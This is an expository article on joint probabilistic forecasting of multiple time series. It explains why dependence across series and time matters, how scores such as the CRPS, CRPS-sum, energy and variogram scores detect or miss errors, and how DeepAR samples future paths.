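# Joint probabilistic forecasting of many time series with neural networks: autoregressive sampling, normalizing flows and diffusion models

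## What a joint forecast is and when it matters

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, usually at even intervals, such as a household's hourly electricity use or a product's weekly sales. Forecasting means estimating the future values of a series from its past ones. Joint probabilistic forecasting does this for many series and many future times together, and gives probabilities for combinations of future values. Three families of neural networks have been prominent in this work since 2017: recurrent models that sample the future step by step, normalizing flows, and denoising diffusion models.

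A forecasting model takes the observed past, called the history, and forecasts the period that follows, called the horizon. It often also takes covariates, which are further inputs such as the day of the week, the product category or a planned promotion. The forecaster knows some covariates, such as the day of the week, for the whole horizon, but others, such as measured temperature, only for the past. Some models accept both kinds, while others require values for every covariate over the horizon too.

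A point forecast gives one number for each future time, typically the mean for a model trained on squared error and the median for one trained on absolute error (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation Model Forecasts*). A line through these numbers is smoother than any future that will actually happen, because averaging cancels the ups and downs of individual outcomes. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution instead. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists typical users: health authorities planning hospital capacity, power-system operators balancing supply and demand, and financial risk managers, who care more about the tails of the distribution than its centre.

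### Marginal and joint distributions

Most probabilistic forecasts give a separate distribution for each future value, called its marginal distribution. The joint predictive distribution covers all the future values together, given the past. With $D$ series and a horizon of $H$ steps, it is a distribution over $D \times H$ values.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use a coin to show how a joint forecast differs from separate forecasts of each toss. One forecaster thinks that each toss lands heads with probability 2/3, independently of the rest. Another thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on every toss, so no score that checks tosses one at a time can distinguish them. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049,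 while the second gives it a probability of 1 in 3.

The same thing happens, less theatrically, with ordinary sums. Take 100 series, and suppose that the forecast for each has a standard deviation of 10. If every pair of series has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{D} Y_i\Big) = D\sigma^2 + D(D-1)\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

If the series are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. With $\rho = 0.1$, the second term adds 99,000 to the variance and the standard deviation rises to about 330, even though every marginal forecast is the same. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to see in a scatter plot of any two of the series, but it has a large effect on the total because the total's variance includes 9,900 cross terms and only 100 individual variances.

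Suppose the forecasts are Gaussian and someone must hold a buffer that the total will exceed only 5% of the time. If the series are independent, the buffer should be about 165 above the expected total. If the correlation is 0.1, the total will exceed that buffer about 31% of the time, and the right buffer is about 543 above the expected total. Adding up the 95% quantiles of the separate series gives a buffer 1,645 above the expected total, which is correct only if all 100 series are perfectly correlated.

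More data about the marginals cannot determine the right buffer. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that, for any set of continuous marginals over two or more steps, there are joint distributions that share those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. In the 100-series example, the marginals are compatible with any standard deviation of the total from 0 to 1,000. Choosing the buffer also requires knowing the dependence between the values, which statisticians can describe separately from the marginals with a function called a copula.

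### Which decisions need the joint distribution

A shop that reorders stock has to cover demand over the whole lead time, the days or weeks until the delivery arrives, so it needs the distribution of total demand over that period. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on the winning entry in the VN2 inventory competition, notes that forecast errors over a lead time can be positively correlated even when demand itself shows little correlation from one period to the next, and that this directly changes the safety stock. A grid operator holding reserves against the combined forecast error of a hundred wind farms needs the distribution of a sum across series. Portfolio loss over a week is a sum across both assets and days.

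Some questions depend on the order of events as well as on a total. Suppose a forecast gives a machine's vibration a 10% chance of exceeding its safety limit in each of the next ten hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If a breach in one hour means a breach in all ten, the chance is 10%. Real machines fall somewhere between these two cases, and a maintenance planner would act quite differently at 10% than at 65%.

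Many decisions don't need a joint forecast. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the examples of a manufacturer who sets furnace alarms from minute-by-minute temperature intervals and a telecom operator who scales capacity separately for each interval. Marginals are also enough for the *expected* total, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whatever the dependence. Users need a joint forecast when they care about the spread of a total, or about a maximum, a duration or a first crossing.

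The financial value of a joint forecast is harder to estimate. In *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming*, Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020) used simulated demand paths to plan the production of several items over several periods. They compared paths from DeepAR, a recurrent neural network, with paths from a first-order autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the one before it. They scored each plan by the gap between its cost and the cost attainable with perfect foresight. DeepAR improved on the simple model by 16% on average, and by 20% for plans optimized against a set of sampled scenarios. This is decent evidence that better simulated futures lead to cheaper plans, but it doesn't isolate the value of the joint distribution, because the simple model also produces joint paths and DeepAR's marginals may have been better.

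Many current systems nonetheless forecast only marginals. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasters pretrained on large collections of series, and lists Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0 as giving only marginal quantiles. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents another such model, states as a limitation that the model's output does not capture dependence between the steps of the horizon or between series. There is a reason to prefer quantiles, since the original Chronos sampled whole paths and its developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after they switched. But anyone who needs to forecast a total must then get the dependence from another source.

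### Dependence across time and across series

The $D \times H$ future values form a grid, with a row for each series and a column for each time step. Values can be dependent along a row. For example, if umbrella sales beat the forecast on Monday, they will probably beat it on Tuesday too. Values can also be dependent down a column, as when a storm on Monday raises sales of umbrellas and boots in every shop. A model can capture one kind of dependence without capturing the other.

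Extending the 100-series example to a week shows the effect of leaving out correlations. Each daily value again has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is 0.1 between any two series on the same day, 0.5 between any two days of the same series, and 0.05, the product of the two, between different series on different days. The table gives the forecast standard deviation of the weekly total, depending on which of these correlations the model captures.

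| | Ignores dependence across series | Captures dependence across series |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores dependence across time** | 265 | 873 |
| **Captures dependence across time** | 529 | 1,747 |

A model that handles time perfectly and treats the series as independent reports less than a third of the true spread.

DeepAR is such a model. In *DeepAR*, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) trained a single network on all the series in a data set, but it forecasts the distribution of one series' future given only that series' own past and covariates. Its paths have realistic dependence over time, but its draws for two different series are independent given those inputs. Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) explain in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* that shared weights can learn patterns common to many series, but if the output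 distribution factorizes over the series, the model still misses the dependence between their values at a given moment. This can happen even when the network reads all the series as input. A model could instead miss the dependence over time, for example by outputting a full covariance matrix for the series at each future step with nothing to link one step to the next.

### The chain rule and sample paths

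A distribution over $D \times H$ numbers sounds forbidding, since $D$ may be in the thousands. One standard way to make it manageable is to split it by time. Write $\mathbf{y}_h$ for the $D$ values at future step $h$. The chain rule of probability says that

$$p(\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_H \mid \text{history}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(\mathbf{y}_h \mid \mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_{h-1}, \text{history}).$$

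This factorization is an identity, so it assumes nothing about the data. It splits one large problem into $H$ smaller ones, each of which involves forecasting the next step given everything before it. A model built this way is autoregressive. The formula factorizes only over time, so each factor is still a joint distribution over $D$ series, and the modeller has to decide how to represent it.

We can also use the factors to simulate the future. For example, a series might stand at 100 today, with each day's value drawn from a Gaussian centred on the previous day's value with standard deviation 10. If we draw 112 for tomorrow, we then draw the next day's value from a Gaussian centred on 112, not 100. The two draws together form one sample path, a simulated future from the joint distribution. Because the second draw depends on the first, the two days' values have a correlation of about 0.7,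 and their sum has a standard deviation of 22.4. If we drew each day's value separately from its marginal, the sum would have a standard deviation of 17.3.

Sampling each step conditional on the earlier ones produces draws from the true joint distribution if the conditional distributions are exactly right. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain that when one of them is slightly wrong, the error enters the inputs of later steps and can propagate. A model that generates all $H$ steps at once avoids this feedback but must learn the whole joint distribution directly.

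Once a model can produce paths, the user no longer needs a formula for the joint distribution. Draw $S$ paths, compute the quantity of interest on each one, and look at the results. If $g$ is that quantity (a total, a peak, the loss on a portfolio) and $c$ a threshold, then

$$\Pr(g > c) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\{g(\mathbf{y}^{(s)}) > c\},$$

which is simply the share of paths on which $g$ exceeds $c$. The same $S$ paths answer a question about next week's total and a question about the first hour above a limit, including questions that nobody had thought of when the model was trained. None of this is new with neural networks. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) sets out the same forward simulation for a statistical model, with cumulative sales among the uses.

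The answers have sampling error. With 100 paths, the estimate of a 5% probability has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so rare events need many more paths. More paths don't correct a model whose joint distribution is wrong. A nearly correct joint distribution limits the loss from acting on the forecast across all decisions with bounded rewards, which accurate marginals alone don't guarantee. Wen and colleagues measure the distance between the forecast and the ideal joint distribution by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$, which is zero when the two agree. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the chosen action and the forecast outcomes, choosing the action with the highest expected reward under the forecast lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$ compared with the best action.

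### The networks and how they learn

Each of these models has to condense the history into a form it can use to forecast. A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time, updating a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from the previous state, the latest value and the covariates. A transformer processes the whole history together. It represents each position, or each short stretch of the series, as a vector, and uses an operation called attention to form weighted averages of these vectors, with weights that it recomputes for every new input. Whether the forecast is joint depends on what the network outputs and how the model draws samples from that output, not on which of these architectures it uses.

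The usual training method, where the model has a density, is maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability or density that the model assigned to what was in fact observed, and training adjusts the network's weights to make its logarithm as large as possible over past data. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of an observed value $y$ is, up to a constant,

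$$-\log\sigma - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term heavily penalizes a narrow forecast that misses, and the first penalizes a forecast that is wider than necessary. The chain rule factors the joint density into one conditional density per time step, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step.

The three families differ mainly in how they represent the distribution. A recurrent model such as DeepAR outputs the parameters of a standard distribution. A normalizing flow turns simple noise into data with an invertible network, so its density can be computed exactly. A denoising diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise, and it generates a sample by denoising pure noise in $K$ steps. It usually has no exact density to maximize, so Rasul and colleagues train their model, TimeGrad, using a bound on the likelihood. The entries on density and sampling for flows and diffusion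 follow the comparison by Besher and colleagues.

| Family | What the network outputs | Does it give a density? | How it samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive recurrent models | Parameters of a distribution for the next time step | Yes, as a product of one factor per step | Draws a value, feeds it back as input, and repeats for $H$ steps |
| Normalizing flows | An invertible map between noise and data | Yes, exactly | Draws noise and passes it through the map once, or once per time step in autoregressive versions |
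| Denoising diffusion models | An estimate of the noise in a corrupted sample | Not exactly; training typically uses a bound on the likelihood | Starts from pure noise and denoises in $K$ steps, either for each time step in turn or for the whole horizon together |

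## How joint forecasts are scored and what the scores miss

A probabilistic forecast is a distribution, but each forecast is compared with only one outcome. A scoring rule takes the forecast $P$ and the outcome $y$ and gives a number $L(P, y)$, where lower is better. Researchers average this number over many forecasts and prefer the model with the lower average.

A usable rule must not reward forecasters for reporting something other than the distribution they believe in. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if, when outcomes come from a distribution $Q$, no forecast has a lower expected score than $Q$ itself:

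$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,L(Q,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,L(P,Y)\quad\text{for all }P.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution $Q$ is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, some wrong forecasts get the same expected score as $Q$.

It is easy to create an improper scoring rule by accident. One example is the average squared distance between the samples and the outcome. Its expected value is the sum of the squared bias, the variance of the outcome and the variance of the forecast, so a forecaster can always lower it by removing the forecast's spread. *Conditionally Whitened Generative Models for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports this quantity as ProbMSE and reasonably classes it as a point-forecast metric, but it does not indicate which forecast distribution is better.

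A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, however much data there is. All real forecasts are imperfect, so the choice of score can determine which model ranks first.

### Five scores and their sample versions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the forecast of a single number. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, then

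$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The first term in the second form is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would favour putting all the probability on the median, and the second term corrects this by rewarding spread. The CRPS is in the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single point. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

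Most neural forecasters supply $S$ samples and no formula for $F$. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the sample version

$$\frac1S\sum_{s}|x^{(s)}-y|-\frac{1}{2S^2}\sum_{s,s'}|x^{(s)}-x^{(s')}|.$$

Waghmare and Ziegel divide the second sum by $2S(S-1)$ instead, which removes a small upward bias. With samples of 8, 10 and 12 and an outcome of 11, the first version gives 0.78 and theirs gives 0.33. With 100 samples from a correct Gaussian forecast, the two differ by about 1%. A third version averages the errors of the forecast's quantiles. *ProbRes* (2026), for example, uses 100 samples to estimate nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so errors in the outer tails have little effect on the score.

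Papers usually score a multivariate forecast by averaging or adding the CRPS over all series and time steps. This score depends only on the marginals, so, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn, it can't detect a wrong correlation over time.

The CRPS-sum, which David Salinas and colleagues proposed in 2019, brings in some dependence. It adds up the $D$ series within each sample path and scores the total at each step:

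$$\text{CRPS-sum}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{CRPS}\Big(F^{\text{sum}}_h,\ \sum_{i=1}^{D}y_{i,h}\Big).$$

Papers often divide the CRPS-sum by the average absolute total across series to make data sets with different scales comparable. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, gives the formula and a reason to use the score, since a portfolio's value is such a total. The CRPS-sum is proper but not strictly proper.

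The energy score generalizes the CRPS to a vector $\mathbf y$ by replacing absolute differences with Euclidean distances:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,\mathbf y)=\mathbb E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\|
\approx\frac1S\sum_s\|\mathbf x^{(s)}-\mathbf y\|-\frac1{2S^2}\sum_{s,s'}\|\mathbf x^{(s)}-\mathbf x^{(s')}\|.$$

The energy score can be computed on a vector of the $D$ values at one step or of all $D\times H$ values. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean distance from the origin. Series with large values dominate the distances, so some papers standardize the series first.

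The variogram score compares differences between pairs of values:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(P,\mathbf y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\frac1S\sum_s|x^{(s)}_i-x^{(s)}_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The power $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are usually equal. Each term compares how far apart two values were forecast to be with how far apart they actually were. The score is proper but not strictly proper.

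The last of the five is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(\mathbf y)$, where $p$ is the forecast's joint density. It is strictly proper and depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome, so density near the outcome but not at it doesn't improve the score. It can't be computed directly from samples, because samples alone don't give a density.

### Errors that leave a score unchanged

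Suppose two shops each sell 100 umbrellas, and every sample path of the forecast has 105 for the first shop and 95 for the second. The forecast total of 200 is correct, so the CRPS-sum is zero, but the CRPS is 5 for each shop and the energy score is $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.1$.

The CRPS-sum can miss wrong centres even when the forecast has a realistic spread. If the shops' sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, and the forecast has the right spread but the same wrong centres, its distribution of the total is still correct. The CRPS-sum therefore equals that of a perfect forecast for every possible outcome, while the expected energy score rises from 4.4 for the perfect forecast to 6.5.

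The variogram score misses a different error, because adding the same constant to all the series in all the paths leaves it unchanged. Suppose the shops sell 100 and 110, and every path has 150 and 160. The difference between the shops is 10 in both cases, so the variogram score is zero, even though the forecast for each shop is wrong by 50. The energy score is about 71 and the CRPS-sum is 100.

The CRPS-sum also ignores dependence over time, because it scores each step separately. In the earlier example of 100 series over a week, one model gave a standard deviation of 873 for the weekly total and another gave the correct value, 1,747. Both had the right distribution for each day's total, so they would get the same CRPS-sum.

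In other cases the CRPS-sum penalizes a model for ignoring correlation, as intended. When every pair among the 100 series has a correlation of 0.1 and a model treats the series as independent, its expected CRPS-sum is about 17% higher than that of a perfect forecast, while the average CRPS is the same for both.

Studies disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in dependence. If two series have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, a forecast with the right marginals but no correlation has an expected energy score only 3% worse than that of a perfect forecast, while the variogram score with $p=0.5$ more than doubles. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) cites several studies that found the energy score insensitive in this way. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) argue that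 the size of the change is a poor guide by itself, because a score that changes a lot may also be noisy. When they used a statistical test that accounts for the noise, the energy score detected errors in dependence comparably well.

Ziel and Berk also propose scoring the copula separately and multiplying the result by a score for the marginals. The product is strictly proper for continuous data, but the copula score requires the true marginal distributions, which the user has to estimate.

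### The forecaster that resembled random noise

In *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022) tested the CRPS-sum on daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. They compared two deliberately crude forecasters with GP-Copula, the recurrent model that Salinas and colleagues had introduced along with the score.

Neither crude forecaster learns anything from the data. The first averages the last observed values of the eight series and forecasts that average for every series, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The second forecasts each series' own last value, also with a little independent noise.

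| Forecaster | CRPS-sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for all series | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each series' last value | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first forecaster beats GP-Copula on the CRPS-sum by 30%, although its CRPS is 48 times worse. It predicts the average of the eight last values for every series. As in the umbrella example, these predictions add up to a sensible total even though the individual forecasts are badly wrong. A model can therefore do well on the CRPS-sum without forecasting any of its series.

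The second forecaster wins on all three scores, which suggests that GP-Copula had learned little of use about these exchange rates, for which the last value is hard to beat. Because the win is not confined to the CRPS-sum, it is not evidence against that score in particular. The comparison is limited to one neural model and one data set, with only five 30-day test windows.

In a separate simulation with two Gaussian series, Koochali and colleagues varied the correlation in the data and in the forecast. A wrong correlation in the forecast barely changed the CRPS-sum when the true correlation was positive, but changed it much more when the true correlation was negative. This matches a direct calculation, in which ignoring a correlation of 0.8 worsens the expected CRPS-sum by about 2% and ignoring one of −0.8 worsens it by about 23%. Koochali and colleagues advise avoiding the CRPS-sum where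 possible and, when it is used, checking the ordinary CRPS first.

### Regions of reliability

The examples above use expected scores, but a real test set is finite. A strictly proper score can distinguish the true distribution from a wrong forecast on average but fail to do so with 30 test windows. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often this happens.

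They built pairs of artificial distributions, one serving as the truth and the other as a forecast with a single known error. They drew outcomes from the truth and forecast samples from both distributions, then computed how much worse the wrong forecast scored. From the mean and variance of this gap over 1,000 trials, they calculated the score's statistical power. This is the probability of detecting the error when the test allows 5% false alarms, so a useless score would have a power of 0.05.

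The study covered 19 kinds of error: 11 in the marginals, six in the correlations, and two in which the forecast has one mode too many or too few. The forecasts had 16 to 4,096 variables, counting each series at each step as one variable. The five scores were the CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score, the negative log-likelihood and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and covariance matrix. Marcotte and colleagues didn't include the CRPS-sum. They set the size of each error so that the log-likelihood would detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes.

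The table gives the other scores' power to detect some of the errors, at the best sample size and averaged over the numbers of variables. Ranges cover different ways of computing a score and, in the second row, both directions of the error.

| Error | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means wrong | 0.77–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread of one variable wrong | 0.40–0.72 | 0.10–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
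| Skewness missing | 0.26–0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Equal correlation between all variables missing | 0.08–0.09 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One of two modes missing | 0.09 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A score's power to detect a wrong forecast can depend heavily on the number of samples. When the forecast means were wrong, the CRPS and the energy score matched the power of the log-likelihood with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 test windows to match the log-likelihood. The variogram score's power stayed below 20% regardless of the number of samples.

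Missing correlations were harder to detect. The energy score reached a power of 50% only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score's power exceeded 20% with up to 128 variables, but more samples increased it little. To match the log-likelihood, both scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of test windows. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best, but it amounts to a Gaussian log-likelihood, which suited the Gaussian test data. It also can't be computed unless there are more samples than variables.

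The undetected correlations were tiny, such as 0.0012 with 4,096 variables. But that many variables form so many pairs that the standard deviation of the total is about 2.4 times what the forecast implies, which would matter to anyone who needs the total.

Marcotte and colleagues then ran a more realistic test, with 9,864 variables, 30 windows and 100 samples. They fitted a neural model to solar production data, treated it as the truth, and damaged its forecasts in three ways. They also calculated the profit a plant operator would lose by acting on each damaged forecast.

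| Damage | Profit lost | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

In this test, the energy and variogram scores detected the missing correlations every time, even with far fewer samples than variables. The errors were larger than in the artificial test. So the joint scores detect gross failures of dependence, and the artificial results are best read as evidence that they may miss subtle ones. The constant shift was the most harmful error, and the variogram score missed it entirely.

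Most published comparisons fall in the unreliable range. The standard benchmarks listed by Marcotte and colleagues combine 240 to 60,000 variables with 100 to 1,000 samples, and all but one have only five to seven test windows. They mainly advise using more windows and more samples. The electricity data set, for instance, has 5,790 time points, but papers typically test on seven windows. They also suggest looking up a score's power to detect the kind of error that would do the most harm, and adding plots and calibration checks. Reporting both the CRPS and the variogram score is an easy improvement, since they tend to fail on different errors.

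### When the likelihood is missing or misleading

These results are a reason to score forecasts by log-likelihood, but diffusion models usually give only a bound on it. Computing the exact density at an outcome would require integrating over all the noisy intermediate states that could have led to it.

An upper bound on a model's negative log-likelihood isn't always enough to rank it against another model. Suppose a flow has a negative log-likelihood of 103, and we know only that a diffusion model's is at most 105. The diffusion model could be better or worse than the flow.

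Another option is to estimate a density from the samples, but Jordan and colleagues call the usual estimator fragile. If the outcome falls in the tail of the samples, the score depends heavily on how much the estimator smooths them, and the problem gets worse with more dimensions. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) left the log-likelihood out of its comparison of multivariate models because the result depended on the choice of density estimator.

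Discrete data cause a different problem. Sales are whole numbers, and solar output is exactly zero at night. A continuous model can place a narrow spike of density on each whole number, with no limit on the spike's height. Shrinking the spikes' width from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the log-likelihood by $\log 100\approx 4.6$ per value, or about 11,000 over 100 series and 24 steps, without making the forecast any more informative about sales. Modellers can prevent this inflation by adding random noise to the data before fitting, which is called dequantization.

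The log-likelihood also depends on the units of the data. Recording power in kilowatts instead of watts raises it by 6.9 per value. Two log-likelihoods are comparable only if both models forecast the same values on the same scale.

### What recent papers report

Researchers still use the CRPS-sum despite the criticism. *ProtoFlow* (2026), which presents a flow-based forecaster, uses it as its probabilistic score, computed from 100 samples on five standard data sets. *Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2026) also compares models by CRPS-sum and adds plots for checking calibration.

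*TimePre* (2025) reports the CRPS-sum but gives priority to "distortion", the distance from the outcome to the nearest of the model's sampled paths. A set of paths scores well if it contains one good guess, regardless of how many of the other paths were close, so distortion can't test whether the forecast's probabilities are right.

Other papers report more scores. *ProbRes* reports the energy score as well as the CRPS. *Conditionally Whitened Generative Models* uses six metrics but says the three distributional ones do not effectively capture dependence over time. *FaCoDiff* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the CRPS, energy score and variogram score for six models on nine data sets.

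*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) shows that a marginal score can miss large improvements in a joint forecast. It takes pretrained models that forecast only marginals and links their draws into joint paths. With 100 paths, every linking method changed the average CRPS by less than 0.02% but substantially improved the joint scores it targeted.

### Reading a results table

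It helps to check first which values a score evaluates together. Li and colleagues compute their energy and variogram scores separately at each forecast step, and their model draws the steps independently, given the history. None of the scores in their main table would penalize this independence between steps, so the table can't show whether the model forecasts weekly totals well.

Marginal and joint scores are most informative when reported together. On solar data, Li and colleagues report that DeepVAR, a recurrent model with a low-rank Gaussian output, had the worst CRPS of the six models but the second-best variogram score. A forecast would produce this pattern if it got the differences between series roughly right but their levels wrong. A good CRPS with a poor variogram score suggests that the marginals are sound but the dependence between series is wrong. A good CRPS-sum reported without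 CRPS could result from large errors that cancel when the series are added.

Small differences in score may be noise. On London electricity data, the diffusion model NsDiff has the lowest energy score, 22.66 against 22.79 for FaCoDiff. But the standard deviations over three runs are 0.34 and 0.18, and the test set has 16 windows, so the two models are nearly tied. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because *TimePre* adds the CRPS-sum over the steps of the horizon while *FinStressTS* averages and normalizes it. A table of results should also include a forecaster that repeats the last value, or last week's values for seasonal data.

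A more direct check of dependence is to shuffle the sample paths, which keeps the marginals the same but removes the dependence. DeepAR's developers did this across time, and Li and colleagues did it across series. Chen and Wang recommend supplementing joint scores with checks of coverage and of the joint events that matter economically. A user who knows which quantity matters can score it directly. For example, a shop that reorders weekly can sum each sample path over the week and compute the CRPS of that total, a proper score in the same units as its stock.

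## DeepAR: sampling the future one step at a time

DeepAR, which Salinas and colleagues at Amazon published in 2017, applies the chain rule directly. A recurrent network outputs a distribution for the next value of a series, and the program samples a value from it and feeds it back to the network as if it had been observed. The main application was forecasting retail demand for hundreds of thousands of products, many of which sell rarely or have only just launched.

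### One network for all the series

Classical forecasting methods usually fit a separate model to each series. DeepAR has one set of weights, trained on every series in the data set, so a product with three weeks of sales can borrow a seasonal pattern from thousands of others. For series $i$ at time $t$, the network updates its hidden state $\mathbf u_{i,t}$ from the previous state, the previous value and the current covariates:

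$$\mathbf u_{i,t}=f(\mathbf u_{i,t-1},\;y_{i,t-1},\;\mathbf x_{i,t}).$$

Here $f$ is a stack of long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which are recurrent layers designed to retain information over many steps. DeepAR applies the same $f$ to the history and the forecast horizon, and only the source of $y_{i,t-1}$ changes. It is an observed value through the first forecast step and a draw from the model after that.

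The state then determines the parameters of a standard distribution. For real-valued data Salinas and colleagues use a Gaussian, with

$$\mu=\mathbf w_\mu^\top\mathbf u+b_\mu,\qquad \sigma=\log\!\big(1+\exp(\mathbf w_\sigma^\top\mathbf u+b_\sigma)\big).$$

The second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. For counts they use the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean $\mu$ and a dispersion parameter $\alpha$, both kept positive in the same way:

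$$\ell(y\mid\mu,\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(y+1/\alpha)}{\Gamma(y+1)\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)}\Big(\frac{1}{1+\alpha\mu}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big(\frac{\alpha\mu}{1+\alpha\mu}\Big)^{y}.$$

The negative binomial distribution that DeepAR uses for count data has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$. With $\mu=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the variance is 4 and the probability of selling nothing is 25%. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 16% of its probability on negative sales.

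Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, summed over series and time steps:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\sum_t\log\ell\big(y_{i,t}\mid\theta(\mathbf u_{i,t})\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the chosen distribution. The sum includes steps in the history as well as the horizon, since the network forecasts the next value at both. During training the network always receives the true previous value, a practice known as teacher forcing, so computing the loss requires no sampling (except where a value is missing, when a draw from the model replaces it as input and the loss omits that term). The same calculation gives the exact density of any future path, which diffusion models usually can't provide.

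DeepAR trains on windows cut from the series at different starting points. Some windows begin before the product existed and are padded with zeros, so that the network learns how new products behave.

### Coping with series of very different sizes

A retailer's bestseller may sell thousands of units a week while most of its products sell one or two. A network that receives raw sales as input, and has to output a mean on the same scale, would need to learn to handle that whole range. DeepAR instead computes a scale for each series from the $T_0$ observations in its history:

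$$\nu_i=1+\frac1{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}y_{i,t}.$$

DeepAR divides each series' inputs by its scale factor $\nu_i$ and multiplies the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation by $\nu_i$. The negative binomial needs whole-number counts, so the model rescales the distribution's parameters instead of the target, multiplying the mean by $\nu_i$ and dividing the dispersion by $\sqrt{\nu_i}$.

Salinas and colleagues also use the scale to choose training windows, sampling each with probability proportional to $\nu_i$. Bestsellers are few and behave differently from slow-moving products, so uniformly chosen windows would include too few of them. With weighted sampling, a product that averages 999 sales a week appears 100 times as often as one that averages nine. This suits a retailer who cares about total volume. It also suits the score they used on sales data, because high-volume products dominate that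 score. Someone who cares equally about every product might prefer uniform sampling.

The scaling matters in practice. In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tested it on daily sales from 6,032 online shops. Dividing by the mean and dividing by the median gave similar results, but both differed noticeably from no scaling.

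### How feeding back samples creates dependence

To forecast, the program runs the network through the history once. It then draws a value from the first forecast distribution, feeds that value and the next step's covariates into the state update, and draws again, continuing to the end of the horizon. This procedure, called ancestral sampling, gives one path, and repeating it $S$ times from the same starting state gives $S$ paths.

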